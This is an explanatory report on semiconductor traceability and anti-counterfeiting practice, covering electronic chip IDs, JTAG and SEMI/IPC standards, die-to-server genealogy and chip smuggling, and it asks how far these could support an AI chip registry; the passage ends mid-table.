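# Existing chip traceability and anti-counterfeiting systems, and how far they could serve as an AI chip registry

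## What would an AI chip registry have to do?

An AI chip registry is a proposed list of individual AI accelerators, the processors used to train and run AI models. It would record which chips exist, who holds each one and where. Interest in it comes largely from US export controls. In August 2022 the US government announced licensing requirements for exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100 accelerators to China and Russia, and Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) describes how later rules covered more chips and more countries. These controls apply to a sale or a shipment, and don't let officials keep track of a chip after a lawful buyer has received it. In December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a US Senate committee that he believes smugglers are moving computers containing the company's chips to China, something he had long denied, according to WKYU's *What we learned from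 Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

Researchers who study possible AI treaties want a registry for a different purpose, to check whether states and companies keep their promises about computing power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates a register of chip owners and locations as highly feasible, and possible in under a year. Whether that is realistic depends a good deal on what the chip industry has already built. Manufacturers number many of their dies and keep long production histories, and military buyers have spent years trying to keep fake parts out of their equipment, but neither group set out to build a registry.

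### From design to data centre

A chip passes through many hands before anyone uses it. The OECD's *Understanding the semiconductor value chain* divides production into design, wafer production, fabrication, and a final stage of assembly, testing and packaging. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Making Semiconductors Brochure* (2018) calls a company that only designs chips "fabless". A foundry manufactures other firms' designs under contract. Nvidia is fabless. It relies on suppliers for wafer fabrication, assembly, testing and packaging, and concentrates on design, quality assurance, marketing and customer support.

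Nvidia sends its designs to foundries, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea. The foundry processes thin discs of silicon, called wafers, in groups called lots. A finished wafer carries many copies of the design, each called a die. During wafer test, while the wafer is still whole, a machine powers up each die and checks whether it works. In many digital chips, the test equipment also writes an electronic identifier into the die at this stage.

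A saw then cuts the wafer into dies. An assembly house mounts the working dies on a substrate, a small board that carries power and signals between the die and the larger circuit board beneath it, then encloses them in a package and tests them again. The package of a modern AI accelerator contains memory as well as the processor. Nvidia buys memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, and uses CoWoS, a packaging technology that places processor and memory close together on a shared base. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test the final products.

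Nvidia's data-centre products are usually modules, subsystems or whole racks of equipment. Its direct customers include computer makers, system integrators (firms that combine equipment from several makers into a working installation) and distributors, which sell on to cloud providers, AI developers and others. The first buyer is therefore often not the company that will run the chip. In its *Segment Information*, Nvidia estimates that end customers in the United States and Europe accounted for 76% of its fiscal 2026 data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan. This is a share of revenue, not of the number of chips sold.

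Half a dozen companies may handle an accelerator before it is running, and each keeps its own records, often with its own numbering.

### Seven functions

A registry that covered this whole chain would have to perform seven functions.

1. A unique identifier for each unit. No two chips share one, and it stays with the chip for life.
2. A complete list of the units that the manufacturer made, including those that failed a test and went to scrap.
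3. Links between die, package, board and server. An inspector in a data centre sees servers. The computing power sits in the packages inside them, and technicians can move a board from one server to another.
4. Authentication, meaning proof that the item is what its identifier claims. A number on a label proves only that somebody printed the label.
5. A current record of each chip's owner and place.
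6. Access for an overseeing body. Officials have to be able to consult the list without depending on the goodwill of the company that keeps it.
7. A legal duty to report changes: sales, moves, repairs that swap parts, losses, destruction.

Manufacturers have their own reasons to want identifiers, production records, links and authentication, which all help them make and sell better chips. A running record of who holds a chip years after the sale is much less useful to them, and official access to that record may be a disadvantage. Proposed registries would include all of these. For example, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that producers, sellers and resellers all report transfers, but leaves open what this would mean for privacy.

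The production list looks like the easier half, since few factories can make such chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that in 2023 there were fewer than two dozen facilities for chips below 14 nanometres, the more advanced generations.

### Five invented chips

A hypothetical case shows why these functions cannot replace one another. A manufacturer makes five accelerators, each with its own identifier, and sells them all. Some months later, an inspector asks every data centre to declare which accelerators it holds.

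| Identifier | First buyer | Declared holder | Where the chip really is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-17 | Server builder K | Cloud provider in Dublin | Dublin |
| A-23 | Server builder K | Cloud provider in Dublin | Dublin |
| A-31 | Server builder K | University in Toronto | Toronto |
| B-04 | Distributor L | Data centre in Oslo | Abroad, after a resale in June |
| B-09 | Distributor L | None | Unknown |

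With only the declarations, the inspector would see four different identifiers, all in the right format, and no sign of a fifth chip. Gaps in the numbering would not show that a chip is missing, because dies that fail at wafer test also leave gaps. Unique identifiers keep the inspector from counting one chip twice, but they do not reveal a chip that nobody has declared.

An inspector who has the manufacturer's complete production list can find the missing chips by crossing off those that were scrapped or destroyed and those that holders declare. Here, the manufacturer made five chips, none were scrapped or destroyed, and holders declare four, so the missing chip is B-09. Nuclear material accountants similarly compare what a plant should hold with what it does hold.

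The subtraction shows that B-09 is missing, but the manufacturer's sales records trace it only as far as Distributor L. B-04 is worse in one way, because it does not show up as missing. The Oslo data centre declared it truthfully in the spring, then sold it in June without telling anyone. To detect the sale, the inspector needs either a rule that sellers must report sales or a visit to Oslo to authenticate the boards in the rack. Without authentication, the operator could show a cheaper board with B-04's number on it.

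### What the existing systems are for

Chip companies built most of their traceability to improve manufacturing yield, the share of dies or packages that work. In a typical use described by the trade magazine Semiconductor Engineering, engineers find that parts whose substrates came from one corner of a manufacturing panel fail more often at final test, which gives them a clue to the cause. Identifiers also let a test machine look up how a die performed at an earlier test before deciding whether to pass it. The industry calls this ability to link one component to its own path through the factory "unit-level traceability".

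Recalls and warranties use the same kinds of record. A manufacturer that discovers a bad lot wants to know which products contain it, and a customer with a broken board gives its serial number to get a replacement. In both cases the holder has a strong reason to identify the product.

These purposes can be served despite gaps in the data that would undermine a registry. An engineer looking for a bad panel corner can usually find the pattern with a few per cent of the parts missing, as long as the sample is large enough. If a registry of 100,000 accelerators lost track of 5%, the 5,000 missing chips would not be a random sample, because smugglers would look for the places where records are weak. A component collects new identifiers at each stage of its life, possibly dozens in all, and Semiconductor Engineering describes gaps where the data from one stage should connect to the next. One software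 manager told the magazine that there should be no potential for outside interference with traceability inside a factory. That may be a fair assumption on a production line, but it is a poor one for a chip that has been through two resellers and a freight forwarder.

### Counterfeits

The other large body of practice exists to keep out counterfeits. *Counterfeit Integrated Circuits* (Guin, Huang and colleagues, 2014) counts a part as counterfeit if it is an unauthorised copy, does not meet the original maker's design or performance standards, comes from an unauthorised producer, is used or defective but sold as new or working, or has false markings or papers.

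Recycled chips are taken from old circuit boards and sold as new. To make a remarked chip, the counterfeiter replaces the printing on the package with a false label, perhaps to sell a commercial-grade part as military-grade. Chips are often both recycled and remarked. DSIAC's *Combating Counterfeit Components in the DoD Supply Chain* cites the C-130J, a military transport aircraft in which investigators found Samsung devices from the 1990s that a company in China had recycled and remarked. Guin and colleagues attributed more than 80% of counterfeit incidents to recycled and remarked parts, though their figure is over a decade old.

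A cloned chip copies somebody else's design, which the counterfeiter gets by reverse engineering or by illegally obtaining the design files. Overproduced chips come from a foundry, assembly house or test site that has legitimate access to the design, makes more than its contract allows and sells the surplus. Out-of-specification chips failed their tests and should have been scrapped, but an insider or a thief sold them. The classification also includes forged documents and chips that someone has tampered with, for instance by adding a hidden circuit.

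Test laboratories look for physical or electrical traces of this history. Under a low-power microscope, an inspector may see faint traces of an old marking below the new one, or the outline that a heat sink left on a supposedly unused processor. X-rays can reveal two die sizes in what should be a single lot, and electrical tests can detect signs of aging. All of these methods depend on some difference between the part being tested and a genuine new one.

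Overproduced chips are hard to detect this way because they may differ very little from authorized ones. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) notes that they have the same specifications as the original, although the foundry may have skipped the full validation. *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips* (2021) presents an electrical test that can identify cloned and recycled memory chips, but notes that it might miss overproduced ones, which usually come from the same designer and factory as authentic chips. A registry based on the designer's orders would leave out the surplus, so the count has to start with the wafers at the foundry and account for every die on them.

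### Genuine chips in the wrong hands

A laboratory that examined a diverted accelerator would correctly report a genuine part, because diversion leaves no physical difference to find. The chip is authentic, it passed its tests, and the papers from its first sale may be in order. Its provenance (where it came from) is sound, but its custody (who has held it since) is the problem.

Huang's testimony concerned chips of this kind. He explained that Nvidia sells to computer makers, who combine its chips with other companies' components and sell the machines to data centres or cloud providers, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him as saying that the smuggling happens "somewhere down the road, from our customers'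 customers' customer". Senators doubted that Nvidia had known as little as it claimed, but the sales structure he described matches the one in its filings.

Investigators can also expect less help from buyers in diversion cases than in counterfeiting cases. The buyer of a fake is normally its victim and wants to detect it, which is why US defence rules can work by placing duties on buyers. The final buyer of a diverted chip wanted that chip, and may have paid extra for it. WKYU reported that Nvidia became aware at some point that Megaspeed, a customer now under investigation for smuggling, did not want it to look at some of the chips in its data centres, and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on a no-sell list in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. Whatever the investigation finds, Nvidia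 had a complete set of serial numbers and still could not see all of the chips it wanted to check.

Nvidia has since moved towards recording where its chips are. In late November 2026 it said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips they have and where, so that the US Commerce Department can audit them. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The requirement is Nvidia's own and applies only to some of its customers. A general legal duty would need a law such as the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress that would oblige chipmakers to track the location of advanced processors and notify the government when they suspect diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb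 China's access to AI chips*.

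## How is an electronic ID written into a chip at wafer test?

An electronic chip ID, or ECID, is a number stored permanently in a die. It usually gives the lot, the wafer and the die's position on that wafer. Two dies cannot occupy the same spot on the same wafer, so these details identify each die uniquely and the factory doesn't have to assign serial numbers. A registry first needs an identifier that stays with the chip for life, and the ECID is the closest thing to one that the chip industry already makes.

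### Writing the number

Wafer test uses a prober, a machine that moves the wafer beneath a set of fine needles until they touch the contacts of a die. A second machine, the tester, powers up the die through the needles and runs the test program. By then the factory has all the information the ID requires. Its production system supplies the lot number. The wafer carries a laser-scribed ID, typically 18 characters long according to Semiconductor Engineering, and the prober's position gives the die's X and Y coordinates, counted in dies rather than millimetres.

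The test program packs these values into a string of bits, in an order set by the chip's designers, and writes the string into one-time-programmable memory on the die. In one common type of this memory, each bit is a metal link, or fuse. The tester breaks a link by driving a current through it, and a later electrical read shows which links are broken. The program reads the bits back to check the write, then saves the ID in the test database with the die's test results.

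Nobody can repair a broken link electrically, but someone could still change the number by breaking intact links. Designers can add a lock to prevent this. Law's *Sidense and Intellitech collaborate on electronic chip IDs* describes a product in which the factory can lock the ID against further programming and leave it readable in the field. Its memory has space for the maker's code, the factory, the wafer, the die's number and X-Y position, its speed and temperature grade, and whether it passed testing. It can also store a hash, a short check value calculated from the other fields, so that a changed bit would cause a mismatch.

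Manufacturers program some of the memory at wafer test and more of it during package test, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Untrusted Analog Components Add Risks For Critical Infrastructure*. The article also lists the version of the test program among the usual contents of an ECID.

An ID by itself gives only the die's original position on a wafer, so an engineer needs the database entry to look up how that die and its neighbours behaved. ECIDs also reduce the amount of earlier data needed at final test. Ken Butler of Advantest, which makes test equipment, told Semiconductor Engineering that if the ECIDs show that a batch came from only five wafers, for example, the tester needs the data for just those five.

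The same database could supply much of the complete production list that a registry needs. Suppose a wafer holds 60 large dies, and the log shows 52 passes and 8 failures. An overseer with the log can list the 52 IDs that should exist as working chips, and can account for the other eight, provided the failed dies were actually scrapped.

The foundry, the chip's designer or a testing contractor may hold the log, depending on who ran the test. In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, nacicankaya argues that TSMC must hold such a log covering every AI chip it has made. This is a reasonable inference from normal factory practice, but the post cites no TSMC document that describes the log.

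### Decoding a die ID from Texas Instruments

Most chipmakers do not explain their IDs to the public. Texas Instruments does so for some of its microcontrollers, small processors that control machinery and vehicles. In Texas Instruments' *Die-ID Registers*, the company sets out a 64-bit number that it programs into each unit during the initial device test. The chip presents this number as two 32-bit words, a low word at the memory address 0xFFFFFF7C and a high word at 0xFFFFFF80. (The prefix 0x marks a hexadecimal number, in which each digit stands for four bits.)

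Take an invented low word, 0x0A4C3C2D. In binary it is 0000 1010 0100 1100 0011 1100 0010 1101. The bits count from 31 on the left to 0 on the right, and they divide into four fields:

| Field | Bits | Binary value | Decimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lot number, lower part | 31–22 | 0000101001 | 41 |
| Wafer number | 21–16 | 001100 | 12 |
| Y coordinate | 15–8 | 00111100 | 60 |
| X coordinate | 7–0 | 00101101 | 45 |

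The die therefore came from column 45, row 60 of wafer 12. A reader cannot read the wafer number directly from the word because the field boundaries do not line up with the hexadecimal digits. The third and fourth digits, 4C, contain the last two bits of the lot number as well as the whole wafer number.

The boundaries are easy to check in Texas Instruments' datasheets. The full datasheet, *TMS570LS Series 16/32-BIT RISC Flash Microcontroller* (2010), labels the lot portion of the low word as ten bits, which leaves six bits in the upper half of that word for the wafer. *RM48L550 Datasheet* (2011) gives every width for a sister chip: eight bits each for X and Y, six for the wafer, and 24 for the lot.

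The low word holds ten of those 24 lot bits. The other 14 are at the bottom of the high word, and Texas Instruments reserves the 18 bits above them. To recover the full lot number, a reader multiplies the upper part by 1,024 (2¹⁰) and adds the lower part. With a lower part of 41, if the high word were 0x00000003, the lot number would be 3 × 1,024 + 41, or 3,113.

A database that kept only the low word would eventually hold identical entries for different chips. The same 32 bits would describe the die at column 45, row 60 of wafer 12 in any of 16,384 possible lots, including lots 41, 1,065 and 2,089.

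The full lot field has 16,777,216 possible values. A company that started a thousand lots a week and numbered them in order would take over 300 years to use them up. Lot numbers could still repeat, for instance if two factories kept separate counts or a company restarted its numbering after changing its software. There seems to be no well-documented public case of this, but the format alone does not rule it out, so a registry would need each maker to commit to never using a lot number twice.

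### The same bits in another layout

The layout varies between products within Texas Instruments. For a related microcontroller with the same two register addresses, Texas Instruments (2022) assigns 12 bits to the X coordinate, 12 to the Y coordinate and eight to the wafer number, and puts the whole lot number in the high word. Software that applied this layout to 0x0A4C3C2D would report an X coordinate of 3,117, a Y coordinate of 1,219 and wafer number 10. An engineer might notice that a wafer with thousands of columns is odd for such a chip, but a program that only stores the numbers would not flag the problem.

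STMicroelectronics' *How to obtain and use the STM32 96-bit UID* (2024) describes a different scheme, the 96-bit ID in the company's STM32 microcontrollers. The first 32 bits give the die's X and Y coordinates on the wafer, with each decimal digit stored separately. The next eight bits give the wafer number, and the remaining 56 give the lot as seven text characters. The ID holds much the same information as the Texas Instruments number, but every field has a different format.

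In *Unique Device ID not unique!*, a thread on an STMicroelectronics forum, gestur (2013) reported two chips with the same supposedly unique ID, and a second user added that all three of their chips matched. They had read three consecutive words of memory, which works on most STM32 chips, but on that series the third word is at a different address. When they read it from there, the IDs were different. The two words they had read correctly did match across the three chips, presumably because those words held the lot and wafer, and the chips came from the same wafer. An inspector's software could make the same mistake and report duplicates among good chips.

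Some IDs are unique only within a product series. Texas Instruments' *Limitations and Variability* (2019) describes a 32-bit number that the company assigns serially in another group of microcontrollers. Two units from different series can carry the same number, so the company advises customers who need an ID that is unique across series to combine the number with the part's identification code.

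A registry could follow the same advice on a larger scale. Companies don't share a numbering system, so two of them could store the same string of bits. Each entry would therefore need the maker, the exact product and the full ID, plus the ID's layout if anyone is to decode it later. Recording this would be tedious but not difficult, at least if the registry covers a few dozen products rather than the whole chip market.

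### Reading the number back

The simplest way to read an ECID is with software running on the chip itself. On an STM32, three lines of code read three words from known addresses. On the Texas Instruments microcontrollers, a program reads two words from read-only registers. If a chip runs no software, another device can read its ID. Texas Instruments (2023) describes an interface chip with a 16-byte ID that another device on the board reads over I2C, a simple link between chips. The company suggests that customers store the IDs of all the chips in a system in a database and check them at startup to see whether it is still the same system.

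An inspector who reads chip IDs through a server's software is relying on that software and on whoever runs the server. The test port provides a more direct way to read the ID from the die, but using it requires physical access to the board.

Engineers usually call this port JTAG, after the Joint Test Action Group, the industry group that proposed it in the 1980s. The port was originally meant for checking the connections between chips on an assembled circuit board. ASSET InterTech, a test-tool company, lists four pins for it: data in, data out, clock and mode select. A fifth pin, for reset, is optional.

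Instructions and data move through the port one bit at a time. According to the working group at IEEE, the engineers' professional association that publishes the JTAG standard, the reader first shifts in an instruction code, which connects a particular register to the port. It then shifts in any further data the instruction needs, and shifts the result out. To read an ECID, the reader sends the instruction that selects the register holding it. Each clock tick then moves the bits one place along until the whole number has come out.

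JTAG had an instruction for identifying chips, IDCODE, long before it had one for reading ECIDs. IDCODE returns 32 bits containing a version number, a device number and a manufacturer code, according to Microchip's *IDCODE; 0x1*. Every unit of the same version returns the same 32 bits, so IDCODE can't identify an individual chip as an ECID can.

Either route requires the chip to be switched on. This is not a problem in a test factory or a running data centre, but a customs officer with a crate of boxed processors would have to rely on the printed labels or power up a sample.

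### What IEEE standardised in 2013

Before 2013, a chipmaker that stored an ECID had to devise its own command for reading it. The IEEE 1149.1-2013 revision added a common instruction, ECIDCODE, and a matching register for reading a value that can "identify and track individual integrated circuits" (IEEE, 2013, introduction).

The revision also extended one file format and added another to make such a reading intelligible. Chipmakers already used the Boundary-Scan Description Language, or BSDL, to describe the test circuits in a chip, and the revision let them name the fields inside a register. A BSDL file for a chip like the one in the worked example could state that bits 21 to 16 hold the wafer number. The Procedural Description Language, or PDL, was new. It describes the steps of a procedure, such as reading a register or setting up a chip for a test. With both files, test equipment can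 operate a chip that the equipment's makers have never seen.

IEEE made all of these additions optional, so a chip that complied with the previous version would normally still comply without an ECID. According to Law, the standard sets the general format of an ECID, but each chipmaker can add fields and decides what numbers the fields contain. The standard covers only test circuits and the languages that describe them, so it does not set up a list of chips.

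Its supporters did expect it to help against counterfeits. IEEE-USA InSight, a publication of IEEE's American arm, reported in 2013 that makers could store a chip's highest tested speed and temperature in the same permanent memory. A buyer with a reader costing less than $250 could then compare the stored grade with the printing on the package. C.J. Clark, who chaired the working group, said this would virtually eliminate counterfeiting by re-marking. Clark was also chief executive of Intellitech, which sells tools for this standard. His claim holds only if the maker stored the grade and the buyer checks it. But the logic is sound for a slow chip sold as a fast one, because a new label doesn't change the grade stored in the die.

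Clark's other suggestion is closer to a registry. He compared ECIDs to the serial numbers on banknotes: if somebody steals a shipment and the owner knows which ECIDs were in it, later buyers can check their chips against a list of stolen ones. A list of diverted accelerators could work the same way, but somebody would have to record the ECIDs in each shipment before it left, which is not part of the standard, and buyers would have to want to check.

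An article in SC Magazine proposed a more routine use, in which the chipmaker would give equipment manufacturers controlled access to its list of IDs and they would check each chip against it before mounting the chip on a board. An ID that was missing from the list, or already used on another board, would suggest a counterfeit. The article presented this as a call to action, so it was evidently not yet common practice.

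IEEE moved the standard to "Inactive-Reserved" on 21 March 2024, a category for standards that have gone ten years without a revision. This administrative change doesn't mean that engineers have stopped using JTAG or that existing chips have lost the instruction. IEEE approved work on a successor in June 2022, and the project page, *Standard for Test Access Port and Boundary-Scan Architecture*, lists that work as active.

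### IDs that outsiders cannot read or decode

A chipmaker can store an ID in a chip without letting customers read it. The product Law describes has a programmable barrier between the JTAG port and the memory. The designer can choose memory locations that the factory writes at wafer test and then blocks from being read through JTAG. This makes sense for secret keys, which should never leave the chip. A company could also use it to hide an ID so that competitors or resellers can't trace its products.

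Perhaps more often, the number is readable but the manufacturer does not disclose how to decode it. A customer asked on a Texas Instruments forum how to decode a radar chip's die ID, since an earlier version of the company's software had explained the fields. An employee replied that he could not share the decoding. Another question on the company's forum, *C5515 Die ID Register Content*, concerns a signal processor whose manual describes a 128-bit unique ID but explains only a few of its fields, including the design revision and a checksum.

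A registry can use an ID that it cannot decode, because an opaque number still distinguishes one chip from another. But an overseer who has the ID's layout and a map of the wafer can work out which IDs that wafer should have produced and look for missing ones. Without the layout and map, the overseer has to accept the maker's list as given.

### Chips without an ECID

An ECID needs memory on the die and circuits to read it. Digital chips can usually include both, but many simple chips have neither. Melissa Grupen-Shemansky of SEMI, the trade association for chip-manufacturing suppliers, told Semiconductor Engineering that many analogue and mixed-signal devices, including some sensors, are made with processes that do not support on-die memory. These devices often have no built-in ID. The same is true of most single components, such as power transistors and capacitors, and a small logic chip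 may not have room for the memory and circuits.

Some chips are exceptions because customers will pay for an ID. STMicroelectronics sells versions of its small memory chips with a locked 128-bit number that it guarantees is unique across the range. It markets these versions for tracking products and detecting counterfeits.

The gap is serious for a military buyer, whose equipment is full of voltage regulators, sensors and radio parts that a counterfeiter can fake. It matters much less to a registry of AI accelerators. A data-centre rack also contains many regulators, but the registry only has to count the processors, which are large digital chips that can carry an ECID.

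### How common are ECIDs?

No public source gives the number of chips or product lines that have an ECID, and general statements from people in the industry don't entirely agree. Semiconductor Engineering describes ECIDs as typical of digital chips. The SC Magazine article called the idea "far from universal", though it reported more use in processors and in chips designed for one customer or purpose. In 2013 Clark thought it realistic that most digital chips would have an ECID with grading information within five years of the new standard gaining some adoption.

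All three statements are consistent with large processors usually having an ID and cheap parts often lacking one. They provide much less information about how many ECIDs an outsider can read with the optional ECIDCODE instruction. Texas Instruments and STMicroelectronics publish an ID and a way to read it in software, but that doesn't show whether their chips support the instruction.

A survey would also have to decide whether to count IDs that the manufacturer does not guarantee. STMicroelectronics advertises its 96-bit ID as unique to every STM32, but a customer pointed out that the manual for one cheaper series does not mention it. A support engineer checked and found that the number was there. The engineer explained that the company does not test the ID in production on that series, so it does not guarantee that the ID is correctly encoded or unique. If two such chips had the same number,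 a registry's operators could not tell whether one was a copy or the factory had made an error.

In advanced chips, the permanent memories that hold ECIDs are becoming less reliable as transistors shrink, and Semiconductor Engineering reports that many design teams have moved towards IDs derived from tiny random differences in the silicon. These IDs contain no lot or wafer number, so somebody has to read each one at wafer test and record it with the die's position. Chips often carry more than one identifier and can have both kinds, but where a maker relies on the random kind alone, only the test database links a chip to its wafer.

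## How is a die followed into a package, a board and a server?

Cutting a wafer separates each die from the position that identified it. Many digital chips store that position in their ECID. An assembly house can also track a die that contains no number by recording each of its moves from the wafer to the finished package. Board makers can then record which packages go on each board, and server makers can record which boards go into each server. Together these records form a genealogy, which a registry would need to connect the foundry's list of dies to the servers that an inspector can see.

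### Following a die that has no number

Wafer test produces a wafer map, a grid in which each cell holds the bin code for one die. The code records a result, such as a pass, a pass at a lower speed or a particular kind of failure. The assembly line uses this map to decide which dies to package, as Secrest explains in *Die Traceability*, an early article on the subject. A machine reads the wafer's ID, downloads the map from the factory computer and places the good dies on a strip, a carrier on which the line builds many packages side by side. The strip has its own ID, typically a laser-scribed square code with room for 22 characters.

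The machine can then create a map of the strip that ties each place on it to a place on a wafer. Here is an invented log of three moves:

| Picked from | Placed on |
|---|---|
| Wafer W7, column 4, row 9 | Strip 310, column 1, row 1 |
| Wafer W7, column 5, row 9 | Strip 310, column 2, row 1 |
| Wafer W8, column 2, row 3 | Strip 310, column 3, row 1 |

This log works without a number inside the die, but every later machine must correctly identify each strip and its orientation. If a line got either wrong, it would store results against the wrong dies, and without ECIDs nobody could catch the mistake by reading the chips.

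A second cut separates the packages, and their positions on the strip are lost too. Amkor's *Unit Level Traceability for Automotive Customers* (2019) describes how Amkor, a large assembly house, keeps track of them. Its equipment scans each strip to confirm that it belongs to the right lot, and a laser then marks a two-dimensional barcode on top of every package. The barcode links to the wafer's ID, the die's position on the wafer, the substrate and the equipment used.

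Some packages don't get a barcode. Custodio, dela Fuente and Abug (2025) report in *DTT* that operators at the chipmaker Ampleon had to type in an identity by hand for each such device at each test. They call this effective for low volumes but impractical for high ones.

Software companies now sell the map-based method as a substitute for ECIDs. In *Assembly Traceability & Analytics Platform* (2026), PDF Solutions promises to trace every device through assembly without them. Dave Huntley, who works for the company, says in Altium's *Thought Leader Article, Dave Huntley, PDF Solutions* that its customers could previously match wafer-test results to final-test results only by lot, and can now match them by die. These are a vendor's claims, but the principle is simple, and Secrest described most of it years earlier.

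### The SEMI standards

SEMI E142 gives assembly-line machines from different suppliers a common format for the maps they all need to read. It covers the data needed to report, store and transmit maps of wafers, frames, strips and trays (SEMI, 2005). According to PDF Solutions' *SEMI E142*, a map can hold the layout, bin codes, device IDs, transfers between carriers, and other data about each device. Four subordinate standards cover the file format and three ways of sending the maps, though factories have not widely adopted one of the three.

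A 2020 revision extended the E142 format to circuit boards and to the reels of tape that carry components. It also added raw materials and process conditions for each device, as Michelle Sun of SEMI reports in *Standard for Substrate Mapping Recently Updated*. Huntley, who chairs the SEMI task forces responsible for E142 and for T23, a standard for device IDs, writes in *Traceability and Security across the Supply Chain* that E142 can now describe any electronic assembly from a wafer to the final system. However, the public summary of the current edition, SEMI's *Specification for Substrate Mapping* (February 2025), still lists only wafers, frames, strips and trays.

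Die coordinates remain a basic problem. Sun (2026) writes in *Major Revision Underway for SEMI E142* that the coordinates in wafer-test data probably do not match E142's, because they depend on the prober and its settings. Suppose a wafer has ten rows, numbered 0 to 9, and the prober counts them from the top while the assembly line counts from the bottom. A die in row 2 at wafer test is then in row 7 at assembly. Software that did not convert the coordinates would give that die the test history of one in the opposite half of the wafer.

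The total number of dies would still be right, so a count would not reveal the error. But an ECID usually contains the prober's coordinates, so an inspector who read a chip's ECID and looked it up in the assembly records could find the wrong package. SEMI is preparing an addition to E142 that would define how to convert between the two systems. SEMI's *Standards New Activity Report Form (SNARF)* (2025) gives July 2025 as the planned date for a vote on it, and by April 2026 the task force was planning one for August and September 2026.

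Two more SEMI standards deal with the identifier itself. T19 covers physical marks on anything from a bare die to a packaged device. The mark contains a unique code and, optionally, manufacturing information (SEMI, 2011). The standard sets requirements for the mark's geometry but does not specify how to write or read it. SEMI reapproved T19 in June 2023.

T23 has a wider scope, covering a device from manufacturing to its use in a finished system. SEMI (2019) intends it for materials suppliers and board makers as well as chip companies, and last revised it in April 2020. Semiconductor Engineering lists three minimum requirements: each device has a unique ID, somebody outside the supplier can read the ID, and the supplier can link the ID to its manufacturing and test data. The ID can be an ECID or a barcode. Before T23, a package's ID did not have to be linked to the IDs of the dies inside.

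An older SEMI standard, T13, was meant to make tracing information easy to transfer for quality control, warranties and security. SEMI last reapproved it in 2010 and now lists it as inactive (SEMI, 2004).

SEMI cannot make anyone follow T23. Huntley explains that the idea was for customers to cite it in purchase orders, check each device's ID, and reject devices whose IDs were unreadable or did not match the shipping information. A registry could rely on the same kind of purchase terms if large buyers of accelerators wanted it.

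### Circuit boards and IPC-1782

A board assembler has to decide how much to record about thousands of parts, most of them cheap. IPC, a trade association for electronics manufacturers, published IPC-1782 in 2016 so that buyers and assemblers could agree on this in standard terms. Michael Ford, in *IPC-1782 Standard for Traceability Supporting Counterfeit Components*, sets out the four levels in the draft:

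| Level | Materials | Manufacturing process | How long to keep the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Part numbers and incoming orders for a whole work order | Significant problems, by batch | Life of the product plus 1 year |
| 2 | Unique material IDs for a batch or work order | Common key data and test results, by board | Life plus 3 years |
| 3 | Unique material IDs as loaded, by board | All key data and test results, by board | Life plus 5 years |
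| 4 | Exact materials used on each board | All available data | Life plus 7 years |

The buyer and the assembler choose the material and process levels separately, which gives 16 combinations. For a registry, detailed material records with only basic process records would be a sensible choice.

A "unique material ID" typically identifies the reel or tray that carries the parts, rather than each part. If a tray holds 20 accelerators and only the tray has an ID, the record for a board doesn't show which of the 20 it contains. However, the draft treats some parts, including processors, as unique materials with their own IDs. IPC (2023) published the latest edition, Revision B, in September 2023, and it also has a separate heading for individual material traceability. So an assembler can record the exact accelerator on each board, provided the contract calls for it.

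Ford's summary also gives the accuracy of the data at each level, ranging from "3 sigma" to "9 sigma". By the usual factory convention, three sigma allows about 67,000 errors per million records, four sigma about 6,200, and six sigma three or four. For 100,000 accelerators, this would mean roughly 6,700 wrong entries at level 1, 620 at level 2, and probably none at level 3. At nine sigma, errors would be too rare for any factory to realistically measure their rate.

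The records form a tree with the finished product at the top, identified by its serial number if it has one. Each subassembly below it has its own tree, so a server's record can link to its boards, and a board's record to its packages. Many boards use parts from the same reel, so their entries link to a single record for the reel instead of repeating it.

Revision A (IPC, 2020) added external traceability, IPC's term for records of goods as they move between locations. These records have fields for the owner of the goods and the place of each event, the details a registry most lacks. But they cover shipments of materials to a product assembler, and the listed events end with the "consumption" of the shipment, so they would not track a finished server to its second owner.

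### The genealogy of one accelerator

Suppose a hypothetical accelerator package contains two compute dies and eight memory stacks. The memory maker delivers each stack as a single part, made of 12 memory dies on top of a base die. The package then contains 2 + 8 × 13 = 106 dies, or 74 if each stack has only eight memory dies. Neither figure includes the shared base beneath the compute dies and stacks.

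The assembly house handles only ten of these parts, the two compute dies and the eight finished stacks. The links look like this:

| Parent | Child | Who records the link |
|---|---|---|
| Server S-70 | Board K-12 | Server builder |
| Board K-12 | Package P-501 | Board assembler |
| Package P-501 | Compute die from wafer W7, column 4, row 9 | Assembly house |
| Package P-501 | Compute die from wafer W12, column 6, row 2 | Assembly house |
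| Package P-501 | Memory stacks M-01 to M-08 | Assembly house |
| Stack M-01 | 1 base die and 12 memory dies | Memory maker |
| Stacks M-02 to M-08 | 7 base dies and 84 memory dies | Memory maker |

A registry used only to count computing power could ignore the memory and keep the first four rows, although an engineer looking for a fault needs all of them.

Suppose the company has built 1,000 of these packages. It used 2,000 compute dies from 40 wafers, 50 from each, and never put two dies from the same wafer in one package. Four packages then fail in the field in the same way, and the engineer looks up their compute dies:

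| Failed package | Compute die on the left | Compute die on the right |
|---|---|---|
| P-501 | W7, column 4, row 9 | W12, column 6, row 2 |
| P-516 | W9, column 3, row 3 | W7, column 5, row 8 |
| P-530 | W7, column 5, row 9 | W15, column 2, row 7 |
| P-544 | W12, column 1, row 5 | W7, column 4, row 8 |

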